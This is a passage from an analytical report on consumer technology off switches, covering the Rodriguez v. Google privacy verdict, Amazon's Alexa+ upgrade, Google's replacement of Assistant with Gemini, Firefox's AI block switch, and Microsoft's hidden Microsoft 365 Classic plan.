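Google calls the records in the right-hand column pseudonymous because they carry a made-up identifier instead of the user's identity. Where the two sets of records overlap, Google encrypts the data and deletes the key after six days, and it forbids employees to join the two sets. The plaintiffs' expert, Jonathan Hochman, replied that these precautions meant little because Google ran the check only after it had collected and saved the data. According to Law360's *Rodriguez et al v. Google LLC et al*, a computer scientist told the jury that Google kept the data in a "shadow account" and used it to sell advertisements.

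The off setting therefore accurately described what users saw in their accounts but not what Google collected. It changed how Google's services behaved but left much of the data collection running, the reverse of a voice assistant's privacy setting that stops the company from saving recordings without changing the answers. Google's setting could help a person who disliked personalised recommendations, but it did much less for someone who did not want Google to know which apps they used.

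### Google's defence

Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued in July 2020. Google did not deny collecting the data, but argued that the collection was basic record-keeping that helped developers see how their apps were doing and showed which advertisements had worked. Its lawyer, Benedict Hur, told the jury that Google had not leaked, misused, shared or sold any data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025). After the verdict, a Google spokesperson said of its users, "when they turn off personalization, we honor that choice".

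Google also argued that it had told users what the setting did. The page with the switch described the setting as a choice about what Google would save "in your Google Account", and the general privacy policy distinguished personal information from data that no longer identified anyone. People who turned the setting off saw an "Are You Sure?" screen with a link to more information about the data Google would continue to collect. Developers had to get consent from their users before using the analytics tool.

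Google's expert on user interfaces called the decision not to mention the collection up front "good UI design" that protected users from "cognitive overload", Law360 reports. Long warnings do put people off reading, but Google could have disclosed the collection in one sentence, as it did after the trial.

Google's claim about personalisation was stronger. Before the trial, Seeborg found no evidence that Google had used the data to build detailed marketing profiles of people with the setting off. The plaintiffs had shown only that Google was technically able to combine the records, and he noted that it made significant efforts to keep them apart.

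### Why the jury found against Google

The jury rejected the argument that users had consented. Its foreman, Michael Bowman, said afterwards that Google's consent language "should be a little more obvious" and that the average user "is probably a skimmer". The "Are You Sure?" screen hinted to careful readers that some collection would continue, but they had to follow a link to another website to find out more.

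Seeborg had already found the wording ambiguous. In 2021, he called Google's public statements on privacy "legitimately confusing", according to Susman Godfrey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. In 2025, he wrote that nothing on the page made it reasonably clear that the switch only separated the data from the user's account. The privacy policy did not make this clear either, because its definitions of personal and non-personal information did not mention the setting. A California privacy law also counts unique device identifiers as personal information, so a user could reasonably expect the switch to cover them. Seeborg asked how users could refuse the collection if the switch had no effect on it, other than by never opening a Google account.

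Google's own documents supported the plaintiffs. *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief and Denying Motion to Decertify* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites a survey Google commissioned, in which participants expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity. In an internal email, an employee called the wording "very deceptive" and wrote that it gave users a "false sense of security". Other internal messages described the company as "intentionally vague" because the truth "could sound alarming to users".

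Google replied that some of these employees did not know the setting well and that they were mostly suggesting improvements. This weakens the emails as evidence of a plan to deceive, but it doesn't account for the survey of users' own expectations.

On 3 September 2025, the jury found Google liable on two of three claims: invasion of privacy under California's constitution, and intrusion upon seclusion, a similar claim developed by the courts. Both require a reasonable expectation of privacy and highly offensive conduct. The verdict covered people who had the setting off at some point between July 2016 and September 2024. *Someone is Always Watching*, a Syracuse Law Review article by Staab, puts the number of devices at 174 million. The plaintiffs had asked for about $31 billion, and the jury awarded about $4.34 per person.

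The jurors did not find that Google had acted with malice, so they awarded no punitive damages. They also cleared it of breaking a California law against taking data from computers without permission. This is hard to reconcile with their rejection of Google's consent defence. They may have thought that Google did not itself access the phones, because other companies' apps sent the data, but they gave no reasons in the verdict.

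### Why users could not have found this out

Everything an ordinary user could easily check suggested that the setting worked. New activity stopped appearing in their account. The data Google still collected came from apps under other companies' names, so a person booking a taxi had no reason to think of Google. The description of the switch said that it controlled what Google saved in the user's account, and users would have had to infer from this that Google also saved data somewhere else.

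Recording a phone's network traffic could have shown that apps were still contacting Google, but not whether Google ran the consent check, where it stored the records or who could combine them. Those details came out because the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand internal documents and question Google's staff under oath in a case that took five years to reach a verdict.

Some Google employees understood the setting no better than users did. In 2019, an employee who worked on Gmail pointed out that the page implied Google should not log the data at all. He suggested explaining that turning the setting off was like being signed out, with "data logged, but not tied to your account". Another employee wrote that teams should not use the data at all when the setting was off, because most users expected that.

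### The January 2026 order

After the verdict, both sides asked Seeborg for further rulings. Google wanted him to break up the class, which would have cancelled the award. It argued that whether the collection was offensive depended on the app. Rodriguez had testified that data from his sleep apnoea and home camera apps was private, but that he did not much mind the Target shopping app sharing data with Google. Seeborg refused to break up the class on 30 January 2026. The core of the case was that Google had collected data after telling people it would not, and it had given everyone the same description of the switch.

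The plaintiffs wanted an order to stop the collection, delete the existing data and destroy any algorithms built with it. Seeborg refused this too, because collecting the data was not illegal in itself. The violation came from Google's misleading description, which Google had since corrected. Google now states at the top of the settings page that it can collect and use data not associated with a user's account "regardless of these settings".

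A company can therefore fix a misleading off switch without changing what the switch does. Google rewrote the description and could keep collecting the data. The Dutch court could order Meta to change its apps because EU law gives users a right to a feed without profiling. The privacy claims against Google gave users no comparable right to a switch that stops data collection.

The plaintiffs complained that the new text was vague and that Google had added no notice specific to the switch. Seeborg thought no reasonable user could misunderstand the text. He is probably right about people who read it, but the jury foreman was talking about people who skim. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, similarly says in Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* (2025) that even a clearer policy helps only users who find and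 read it.

An Apple setting did limit what Google received. About halfway through the period covered by the lawsuit, Apple began asking iPhone users whether each app could track them. If they refused, Google did not get the phone's advertising identifier. Google argued that people's answers to Apple's question showed what they had consented to, but Seeborg found no evidence for this. People who allowed an app to track them had still turned off Google's own setting and expected that to work.

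### How much the data was worth

The plaintiffs also asked for $2.36 billion of Google's profits, based on an estimate of $4.14 billion in revenue. Their expert took Google's US revenue from the relevant advertising products and narrowed it to signed-in users with the setting off. He then multiplied that amount by the percentage that Google "attributes" to conversion measurement, which tracks whether an advertisement leads to a purchase or download.

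Google's expert explained that this percentage is the share of ad spending that leads to conversions. If an advertiser spends $100 and $55 of it leads to downloads, Google attributes 55% of the revenue to conversion measurement, even though the advertiser spent the $55 before anyone measured the result. To find the value of the data, the plaintiffs needed to compare what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without those measurements, which they had not done.

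The profits may have been much smaller than the plaintiffs claimed, because about 80% of advertisers also used outside companies to measure results. But one Google witness testified that losing the data would "cripple" Google Analytics, and another called the data essential to the advertising services. Google had a business reason to keep collecting it, even if nobody could reliably estimate the profits. Judge Seeborg refused to award them because the plaintiffs' estimate was unsupported and because the plaintiffs had already had the chance to win adequate damages from the jury.

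### The August 2026 refusal and the appeal

On 30 March 2026, Google again asked Seeborg to reverse the verdict, MediaPost's *Google To Judge* (2026) reported. Google argued that collecting pseudonymous data cannot be highly offensive, and cited a decision in favour of Microsoft by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The decision was probably *Popa v. Microsoft*, from August 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that *Popa* requires plaintiffs to show that the specific information collected caused a harm similar to the highly offensive intrusions that courts have traditionally recognised.

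In late August, Seeborg refused to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict against Google. "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," he said, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). He reasoned that the content of the data could not be separated from Google's promise not to collect it, and that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading its users, according to Drecksler's summary in *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026).

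On 28 August, Seeborg awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $146.8 million, a third of the fund, according to the legal blog post *Class Counsel Awarded About $146.8 Million In Attorney's Fees In Privacy Action*. The fund had grown with interest to $440.3 million by March, so the fees would leave about $3 per person before other costs. Seeborg gave as one reason for the large fee that few people would sue alone for such a small sum. Without a class action, a misleading switch could affect millions of people without a case ever reaching a jury.

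Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September 2026 but had not presented its arguments two days later, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). If Google repeats its argument about pseudonymous data, the Ninth Circuit will have to decide whether a broken promise can make otherwise lawful collection highly offensive. A ruling for Google on that point would make it harder to sue over a misleading off switch unless the data was sensitive.

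## Alexa and Google Assistant: returning to the older assistant

Google kept its tracking switch after losing in court and rewrote the description, but both Google and Amazon have removed some of the simpler options from their voice assistants. In March 2025, Amazon ended on-device speech processing on three models of its Echo smart speakers and displays. Around the turn of 2026, it moved members of its Prime subscription programme to a new version of Alexa without asking them, though they could return to the old one. In September 2026, Google began removing the option to return to Google Assistant on Android phones.

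### Fixed commands and open conversation

The older assistants work mainly by converting speech to text and matching it to a list of intents, which are actions that developers have programmed in advance. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matches the timer intent, which needs only a duration, and ordinary code then starts the timer. The same words nearly always produce the same result, and if nothing matches, the assistant replies that it can't help.

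Alexa+ and Google's Gemini use large language models, which interpret a request, compose a reply and can choose tools to carry the request out. They can therefore handle wording that no developer planned for, but the same command may not always lead to the same action. Amazon (2026) describes conversations with Alexa+ that continue for days, and agentic functions such as ordering takeaway, reserving a table or booking a ride. Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, describes a shift from a command-based tool to a "home manager", according to Fortune (2025).

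A person who goes back to the older assistant gives up these functions but gets a system that fails in a simpler way. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German commentary by Martin Thalberg, describes how Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating when he named a lamp and the brightness he wanted. He preferred the old Alexa's reply that it didn't know how to help. When an assistant declines a command, the user can walk to the light switch instead of having to notice and undo a wrong guess.

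### Timers, alarms and calls

Most of the evidence that the newer assistants are less reliable comes from user complaints. *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'* (Sharma, 2026) collects some from a Reddit discussion. One person wrote that most attempts to make a phone call failed because Gemini could not find the contact or called a business with a similar name. Another, who had used Google Assistant mainly for cooking timers, found them so unreliable on Gemini that they now asked their partner, who has an iPhone, to set them. Others had to ask several times for an alarm. In cars, Gemini often failed to recognise a contact when the driver asked to navigate to that person's address, and one user's commands froze for a minute or two before Gemini cancelled them.

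Users of Alexa+ describe similar problems, including slow responses and trouble with simple music requests. PiunikaWeb (2025) also reports that smart home routines stopped working properly, and that some people who needed Kindle books read aloud for accessibility reasons lost that feature. In November 2026, Wood (2026) reported more of these complaints from Reddit in *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones*.

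These reports show that the failures happen but not how often, because people whose timers work have little reason to write about them. Reviewers also disagree about how well Alexa+ controls a smart home. Thalberg found that it confused rooms and devices, while Consumer Reports called it a big step forward, despite an occasional "weird glitch".

Amazon reports that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the original Alexa, which suggests that many people find it useful. However, the figure draws on an early-access programme that millions had asked to join, so these customers were probably more enthusiastic than the average Echo owner. The figure may also include commands that people had to repeat. A fair comparison would give both assistants the same everyday commands and count the errors.

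### March 2025: Amazon ends on-device processing

Echo devices normally send a recording of each request to Amazon's cloud. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" let some devices process the audio themselves, but Amazon withdrew it to make way for the new assistant. The setting was closer to a privacy setting than to a fallback mode, but a company could also use Amazon's stated reasons to withdraw a fallback.

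According to Jackson's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025), the setting worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only for US users with the device set to English. On 14 March, Amazon emailed the people who had it switched on, and two weeks later it ended the setting. Most Echo owners had been sending their recordings to the cloud all along, so Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* was wrong to say that the change would affect all of them.

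Amazon moved the affected users to "Don't Save Recordings", under which it deletes each recording after processing it. It also disabled their Voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking. People who had kept their recordings at home therefore had to start sending them to Amazon, and could use Voice ID only if they let the company save their recordings.

Many news reports repeated that less than 0.03% of customers had used the setting. WFTV, a Florida television station, traces the figure to a statement Amazon gave the New York Post. The statement Amazon sent to Popular Science on 18 March uses much of the same wording but omits the figure. The only source for the figure is therefore Amazon itself, and the reports don't make clear whether "customers" means everyone with Alexa or only people whose devices had the setting.

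Suppose 2% of Alexa customers had one of the three models and met the language and country conditions. If 0.03% of all customers used the setting, that would be 1.5% of those who could. This share is still small, but it is 50 times the published one.

### The automatic upgrade to Alexa+

By late December 2025, Amazon had begun replacing the original Alexa with Alexa+ on Prime members' devices. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* reported that Amazon's message to them said the upgrade "takes just a few minutes and won't require any action from you". Members could not decline the upgrade in advance, but they could return to the older assistant afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, found that users objected more to the lack of a choice than to the new assistant itself,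 and that many noticed the change only when Alexa sounded or behaved differently.

Amazon's help page *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* says that people can return their devices to the original Alexa by saying "End Alexa+" or deactivating the service on a website. But the original Alexa comes back with Follow-Up Mode turned on, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word, so anyone who doesn't want this has to turn it off separately. People also can't deactivate the limited version of Alexa+ in the Alexa app and on Alexa.com.

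Reports differ on how well the exit command works. Some Reddit users said they repeated it several times without success, and a handful said Alexa responded by explaining the benefits of the upgrade. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon's Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* advises readers to keep asking if this happens. The guide found that one successful request switched every device on the account, whereas PiunikaWeb described a separate command for each device.

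If these reports are accurate, the exit has a design flaw. Someone who wants to leave because the assistant misunderstands commands has to rely on it to understand the exit command. The Simplex architecture avoids this problem by keeping faults in the complex part from affecting the simple one. Amazon could do the same by having ordinary code recognise the exit phrase before the language model interprets it, or by putting a plain switch in the app. People can already use the deactivation page on the website instead of the voice command, but only if they know about it.

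Reports about advertising conflict. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) cites a user who said they were "flooded with ads" after going back to the original Alexa and returned to Alexa+ to escape them. Make Tech Easier's writer saw more ads on Alexa+ and fewer after leaving it. Two anecdotes can't show whether Amazon advertises more to people who switch back, but this would be easy to test with two similar accounts, one on each assistant.

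### September 2026: Google removes the way back

Google first planned to retire Assistant on phones in 2025, then postponed this to 2026 (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). In early August, it emailed users that it would remove access over several weeks, starting on 4 September. Once the change reached a device, its owner could no longer use Assistant or switch back to it (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*).

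By the end of September, the "Switch to Google Assistant" option had disappeared for many people. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could not find it on three phones from different manufacturers. In the Reddit discussion that followed, some people also complained that Gemini kept coming back after they had disabled it. Their posts are the only evidence for that claim, but Google's email and checks by journalists confirm that Google removed the option to return.

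Simons notes that Assistant could carry out some commands without an internet connection, whereas the Gemini app has no offline commands. People who preferred Assistant therefore lose not only a familiar product but also some basic functions when they have no signal, even though Google says on its support pages that Gemini can handle the same commands and also allows more natural conversation.

### Where the older assistants remain

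The original Alexa is still available. Thalberg returned to it in Germany and wrote about it on 5 November 2026, and Amazon's help page gives no date for retiring it. Google Assistant is also still available on some devices.

| Product | Can people use the older assistant? |
|---|---|
| Echo devices upgraded through Prime | Yes, after ending Alexa+ |
| Echo devices without Prime or an Alexa+ subscription | Apparently, since the full Alexa+ requires one or the other |
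| Alexa app and Alexa.com | The limited Alexa+ chat stays on |
| Most Android phones and tablets, and devices paired with them | No |
| Android phones that don't meet Gemini's requirements, or in regions without it | Yes, until Google completes the retirement |
| Google smart speakers and displays | Yes |

On phones, hardware and region therefore determine whether an owner can keep Assistant. Someone who prefers it can stay with it if their phone is too weak to run Gemini, but not if they have a new phone.

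Amazon has a commercial reason to keep the original Alexa for now. It charges people without Prime $19.99 a month for full access to Alexa+, so it needs an assistant for Echo owners who don't pay. Prime members who dislike Alexa+ also benefit, although Amazon probably did not keep the original for them. If Amazon made Alexa+ free on all devices, it would have much less reason to keep the original.

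### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Amazon said it was ending on-device processing because it was concentrating on the privacy controls that customers used most and because its generative AI features relied on the cloud.

Uptake was probably low, but that is weak evidence that people did not want the setting. It was neither widely used nor widely available, according to an Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. People had to own the right device, learn that the option existed and turn it on. X's chronological feed was not the default either, but it had a visible tab, and about a quarter of participants in the X experiment were already using it when they joined.

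The automatic upgrade gave Amazon a better measure of demand for the original Alexa, because it must know how many Prime members went back. Its announcement gives total use of Alexa+ but not this number, which would still understate demand if exit commands failed or people never learned about them. A fairer test would offer a random group of customers both assistants with equally prominent buttons, then check which one they were using a month later. If only 1% were using the original, the argument from low demand would be strong.

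The argument about the cloud is sound for Alexa+, because large language models of the kind Amazon uses need far more computing power than a small speaker has. But it doesn't explain why Amazon ended on-device speech processing for people who had no interest in Alexa+, since the original Alexa had worked with it. WFTV quotes one of them complaining that they couldn't opt out, despite never intending to use the new service.

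Jackson suspects that Amazon wanted more voice data for training its AI. That may be true of the company's wider plans, but it doesn't explain this change well, because Amazon moved the affected users to a setting that deletes their recordings after processing.

A more convincing reason is the cost of maintaining two systems, though Amazon didn't put a figure on it. On-device processing was a major engineering project. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* describes how developers had to compress speech recognition, which runs on several powerful servers in the cloud, to fit on a small speaker. Every later change to Alexa would have had to work with that version too. Amazon had reason to avoid that expense, since its devices business reportedly lost $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

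Much of this cost stays the same however many people use the older system. For example, if keeping an old assistant secure and compatible cost $20 million a year, that would be $2 per user with 10 million users but $100 per user with 200,000. The company influences how many users remain because it chooses the default. If it moves everyone to the new assistant and makes a spoken command the only way back, the older system soon looks too expensive for the few people still using it. A cost argument against keeping the older system is therefore stronger if the company gave people a fair choice before counting how many still used it.

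Cost explains less of Google's decision in the short term. Google still has to run Assistant for speakers, displays and some phones, so removing the option from newer phones saves only part of the expense. The full saving comes when Google retires Assistant everywhere. Closing a large service in stages is normal, but here it meant that Google took the choice away from many people while the system they wanted was still running.

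### Withdrawal as a form of resistance

Meta resisted its users' choice of a simpler feed by making them select it repeatedly. Withdrawing a fallback resists that choice more completely, because nobody can use the mode anymore and it can't prevent any more harm, however safe it is. It also fails the persistence condition for a real fallback, since the user's choice doesn't last past the update that removes the mode.

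Companies routinely retire old software, and few people would expect Google to maintain Assistant forever, so withdrawing an older system isn't always resistance. It looks more like resistance if the replacement can't yet do the same jobs, or if the company moves people off the old system and then cites the small number of remaining users as a reason to retire it. After a long postponement, Google gave about a month's notice of a definite date, but it still removed Assistant before Gemini had replaced its offline commands. Amazon's automatic upgrade is a milder case because people could undo it.

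Users have little legal support for keeping an older voice assistant. The right that Bits of Freedom enforced against Meta covers recommender systems on very large platforms, so it doesn't oblige Google to keep one available.

A company could reduce the need for a second assistant by making the new one handle simple commands in the old way. Amazon already has software that directs each Alexa+ request to one of several models, and the company acknowledges "an inherent tension when balancing accuracy and speed", according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres. Amazon could send commands for timers, alarms and lights straight to fixed code and use the language models only for open questions. Thalberg asks for roughly this when he writes that Alexa should carry out a smart home command directly instead of interpreting it creatively. This would also help people who never look for a fallback.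 Someone who objects to having a language model in the house at all would still need a way to turn it off.

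## Firefox and Microsoft 365: software with the AI turned off

In February 2026, Mozilla added a single switch to Firefox that blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, meaning those that produce new text or other content. Microsoft sells a cheaper Microsoft 365 office software plan without its AI assistant, Copilot, but Australia's competition regulator alleges that the company hid this plan from about 2.7 million customers.

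### What Firefox's switch turns off

Mozilla added the "Block AI enhancements" switch to the desktop version of Firefox 148, released on 24 February. *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists the five features the switch covered at launch: web page translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, link previews with key points, and a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user turns the switch on, all five disappear, along with the pop-ups that promote them. The switch also blocks any generative AI feature that Mozilla adds later.

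Users can block everything and then make exceptions for features they want, such as translation, and future features will stay blocked. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, blocking a feature that runs on the user's own computer also deletes any AI model Firefox has downloaded for it, so the model can't keep running after the feature's button is hidden.

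Mozilla promises that these choices will stay in place across updates. If they do, the switch is a real fallback. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can check whether they do far more easily than they could check Google's tracking setting.

The switch doesn't affect websites or search engines, so a search page can still show an AI-written answer above its results. Browser extensions lose access to Firefox's own AI but can still send data to outside AI services. Older machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalises content also keeps running, because Mozilla doesn't count it as generative AI.

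Mozilla is inconsistent about what counts as generative AI. Its help page says that Firefox translates pages with generative AI, which is why the switch covers translation. Its chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, describes translation as machine learning and contrasts it with features that feel closer to generative AI. He acknowledges in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that "AI" has no agreed definition. A person who only dislikes chatbots may therefore lose translation unexpectedly, while a person worried about profiling may wrongly assume that the switch stops all personalisation. Mozilla reduces this problem by listing each feature beside its own menu.

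### Are the features on by default?

Sources conflict on whether Firefox's AI features are opt-in or opt-out. The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Mozilla described its AI plans as fully opt-in. A later Mozilla blog post, which a Windows forum copied under the title *Firefox offers AI controls*, presents the controls as a way to opt out.

Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* explains how both descriptions can be partly right. The block is off until the user turns it on. In the instructions, "Available" means a person can see and use a feature, and "Enabled" means they have opted in to it. Firefox can therefore offer an AI feature to people who never asked for it, but they still have to choose to use it.

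This description of opting in is fair for the chatbot, which does nothing until someone opens the sidebar and types. It fits tab groups less well, because someone who groups a few tabs has not necessarily asked for AI. Mozilla says that when a user creates a group, Firefox uses generative AI to interpret the tab titles and suggest a name.

### What the 1% figure shows

Enzor-DeMeo writes that the switch was one of his first decisions as chief executive, after his plans for AI in Firefox met a backlash, but that "almost nobody used it". In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features.

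This is reasonable evidence that few Firefox users object to the AI features strongly enough to change a setting. Most of them probably chose Firefox over the browser that came with their computer, so they may be more willing than average to look through settings. The switch is also simple and free, and blocking the features doesn't disrupt the rest of the browser.

It is weaker evidence that the other 96% want the AI. People who never open the chatbot already avoid most of what they might dislike about it, so they gain little by blocking it. Some of the strongest objectors may have left Firefox before the switch arrived. If Mozilla counted users through the usage data Firefox sends back, it missed people who had turned that reporting off, and they seem especially likely to turn off AI as well. People also have to find the switch in the settings, whereas X's chronological feed had its own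 tab.

Enzor-DeMeo also warns against concluding that people love AI. He cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In his view, people value being able to turn AI off even if they don't do it. That is plausible, since someone may keep using Firefox because they know they can block future AI features. But reassurance doesn't reduce harm in the full mode, and his conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to keep adding AI features.

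Amazon reportedly cited low use when it withdrew on-device speech processing, whereas Enzor-DeMeo thinks Mozilla can keep its switch even if few people use it. Keeping it probably takes Mozilla little effort, because Firefox with the AI blocked is mostly the same browser.

### The cheaper plan behind the cancel button

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. It raised the annual price of the Personal plan from 109 to 159 Australian dollars (A$) and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft then sent two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically and published a blog post, according to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's statement *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*. The regulator alleges that these messages gave subscribers two choices, to accept Copilot at the higher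 price or to cancel.

There was also a Classic plan, which kept the existing features at the old price without Copilot. To find it, subscribers had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The regulator learned about this partly from customers who had found the plan while cancelling and from discussions on Reddit.

In October 2025, the ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. It alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the Classic plan so that more people would stay on the more expensive plans. The case covers only plans for home use.

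Microsoft had a clear financial reason to prefer the Copilot plans. If all 2.7 million customers renewed for a year at the higher price, they would pay A$108 million to A$135 million more than before. The gain from hiding the Classic plan would be smaller, because some customers wanted Copilot and others cancelled or found Classic. Mozilla, by contrast, loses no subscription fee when someone blocks Firefox's AI.

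The penalty could exceed the company's benefit from the breach. The maximum for each breach is A$50 million or three times that benefit, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can replace the "three times" figure with 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

### Microsoft's apology and refunds

On 6 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers, writing that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It emailed them details of both plans and offered those who switched to Classic by 31 December a refund of the difference in price since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. A person who had renewed an annual Personal plan at A$159 would get back A$50. CX Today's *Microsoft’s Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* reports that some eligible customers received the wrong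 link and that Microsoft apologised again.

The offer helped people who still wanted Classic a year later, but gave nothing to those who would have chosen Classic in 2024 and had since come to rely on Copilot, or to those who had cancelled their subscriptions to avoid the price rise.

The email also warned that Classic would get security updates but might not get new features. Someone who leaves Copilot may therefore miss later non-AI improvements to Word or Excel. This could make Classic less attractive every year, even though it is cheaper. Firefox users who block AI, by contrast, still get the browser's other improvements.

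### Was Classic a real option or a retention offer?

Microsoft has since filed its defence, which the Australian law firm Maddocks analyses in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). The company admits that neither the emails nor the blog post of October 2024 mentioned Classic. But it calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people who had started to cancel, and says it always planned to discontinue it. Many companies offer a discount to customers who are about to leave without advertising it to everyone else.

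Microsoft also argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, and that adding Copilot therefore did not require separate consent. Its emails to subscribers included instructions for managing or canceling their plans. In January 2025, it explained in a blog post that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time.

Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments. Under Australian law, silence can be misleading if customers would reasonably expect a company to tell them something that affects their decision. The court will consider the overall impression that the messages gave an ordinary reader. A subscriber who read that they could pay more or cancel had little reason to look for another plan. The January post is Microsoft's better evidence, but it informed only the people who saw it. The renewal email in the ACCC's example arrived three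 months later, in April 2025, and still left out Classic.

The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026. Nine days later, Britain's competition regulator opened its own investigation into the price rise and the Classic plan, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. Gelling (2025) reports in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* that New Zealand's Commerce Commission had declined to investigate a complaint about the same practice.

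Whatever the courts decide, hiding a simpler option can reduce its use as much as Meta's practice of making people select it repeatedly. Hiding may also be harder to notice, because people have no reason to complain about an option they don't know exists. Microsoft also plans to discontinue Classic, which would take the option away even from people who found it, much as Google withdrew its older assistant.

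### Turning Copilot off without changing plans

Subscribers can also turn Copilot off inside the apps, though they still pay for the more expensive plan that includes it. According to Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide from the British consumer group Which?, users have to untick "Enable Copilot" separately in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on every device, so someone with a laptop and a desktop has to change the setting six times.

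| | Firefox's block | Copilot checkbox | Microsoft 365 Classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people find it | Browser settings | Options menu in each app | Mainly the cancellation process, until Microsoft's emails in November 2025 |
| What it turns off | Firefox's own generative AI, including future features | Copilot in one app on one device | Copilot across the plan |
| Price in Australia | Free | Same as with Copilot | A$40 or A$50 a year less than with Copilot |
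| Drawback | Turns off translation unless the user makes an exception | People have to repeat it | May miss new features, and Microsoft plans to end it |

A Which? support adviser told Morgan that Copilot in the Office apps is by far the AI feature members most often ask to remove. People who contact a support service are not typical users, and they are unlikely to ask for help with a feature they turned off easily. Still, their requests suggest that low use of Firefox's switch is a poor guide to demand for a similar switch in other software. Copilot's buttons appear in programs that many people use for hours a day, while much of Firefox's AI is easy to ignore.

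### Edge's switch for on-device AI

Microsoft's Edge browser spreads its AI settings over several menus, an arrangement Windows Central considers worse than Firefox's single switch. In October 2026, Microsoft began testing a switch for on-device AI in Edge Canary, an early test version of the browser. Vivek (2026) notes in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI* that it wasn't clear exactly what the switch turned off.

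*Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge* (Brink, 2026), a tutorial dated 27 October, describes the setting, which appears under "Copilot and AI" from Edge 158 onwards and is off by default. According to the setting's description, Edge can use AI models on the device to power "supported features", which might not work when the setting is off. The description doesn't list these features, so a user can't tell what they will lose or check afterwards whether everything has stopped.

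The label also suggests that the switch doesn't affect AI that runs on Microsoft's servers. Turning off that AI instead might protect privacy better, because a model on the user's computer can work without sending data anywhere. If a feature switched to a server whenever the local model was unavailable, turning off on-device AI would send more data to Microsoft. The switch would still suit someone who mainly wants to save disk space or doesn't want a language model on their computer.

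A switch that turned off everything Microsoft calls AI could make the simpler mode more dangerous than the full one. Microsoft's *AI innovations* includes Edge's scareware blocker, which uses machine learning to detect web pages that frighten people with fake warnings. Turning it off along with Copilot would expose users to more scams. Mozilla avoids this problem by leaving older machine learning out of its switch, though this means the switch doesn't turn off all AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search* reports that Microsoft has also released tools to turn off AI in its Bing search engine.

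### What business administrators can turn off

Employees often can't make these choices themselves. Morgan notes that people signed in with a work or school account may not see the Copilot checkbox, because the available controls depend on how their organisation set up the software.

Administrators have more detailed controls. Microsoft's *Configure and manage connected experiences with Edge Connected Feature Control (CFC)* describes a central policy for turning individual Edge features on or off, including translation, a writing tool and automatic tab grouping. The policy is off by default, so the features stay as they are until an administrator enables it. Microsoft says administrators can also decide whether Copilot may read the web page or PDF an employee has open. Pureinfotech's *Stop Microsoft Edge from downloading AI models on Windows 11* explains another policy that stops Edge from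 downloading and using local models.

But an administrator can't always control what happens on the software company's servers. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* warns that a business can hide an assistant from its employees while the system behind it keeps processing data. A later update can also reverse the setting. In April 2026, Google introduced Workspace Intelligence, which gave its Gemini AI access to customers' email, files, chats and calendars by default. It went live within one to three days of the announcement, and turning off a data source can take up to 48 hours to have full effect.

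Turning the AI off also doesn't undo what it has already done. Robert Kirk, who runs an AI company, told TechTarget about a large broker-dealer that added language software to its system for checking emails. Staff had spent months approving a list of words for the system to flag, but the new software went beyond the list and flagged millions of items. The broker-dealer shut the system down, but it still had to review the emails for possible violations and didn't have enough staff.

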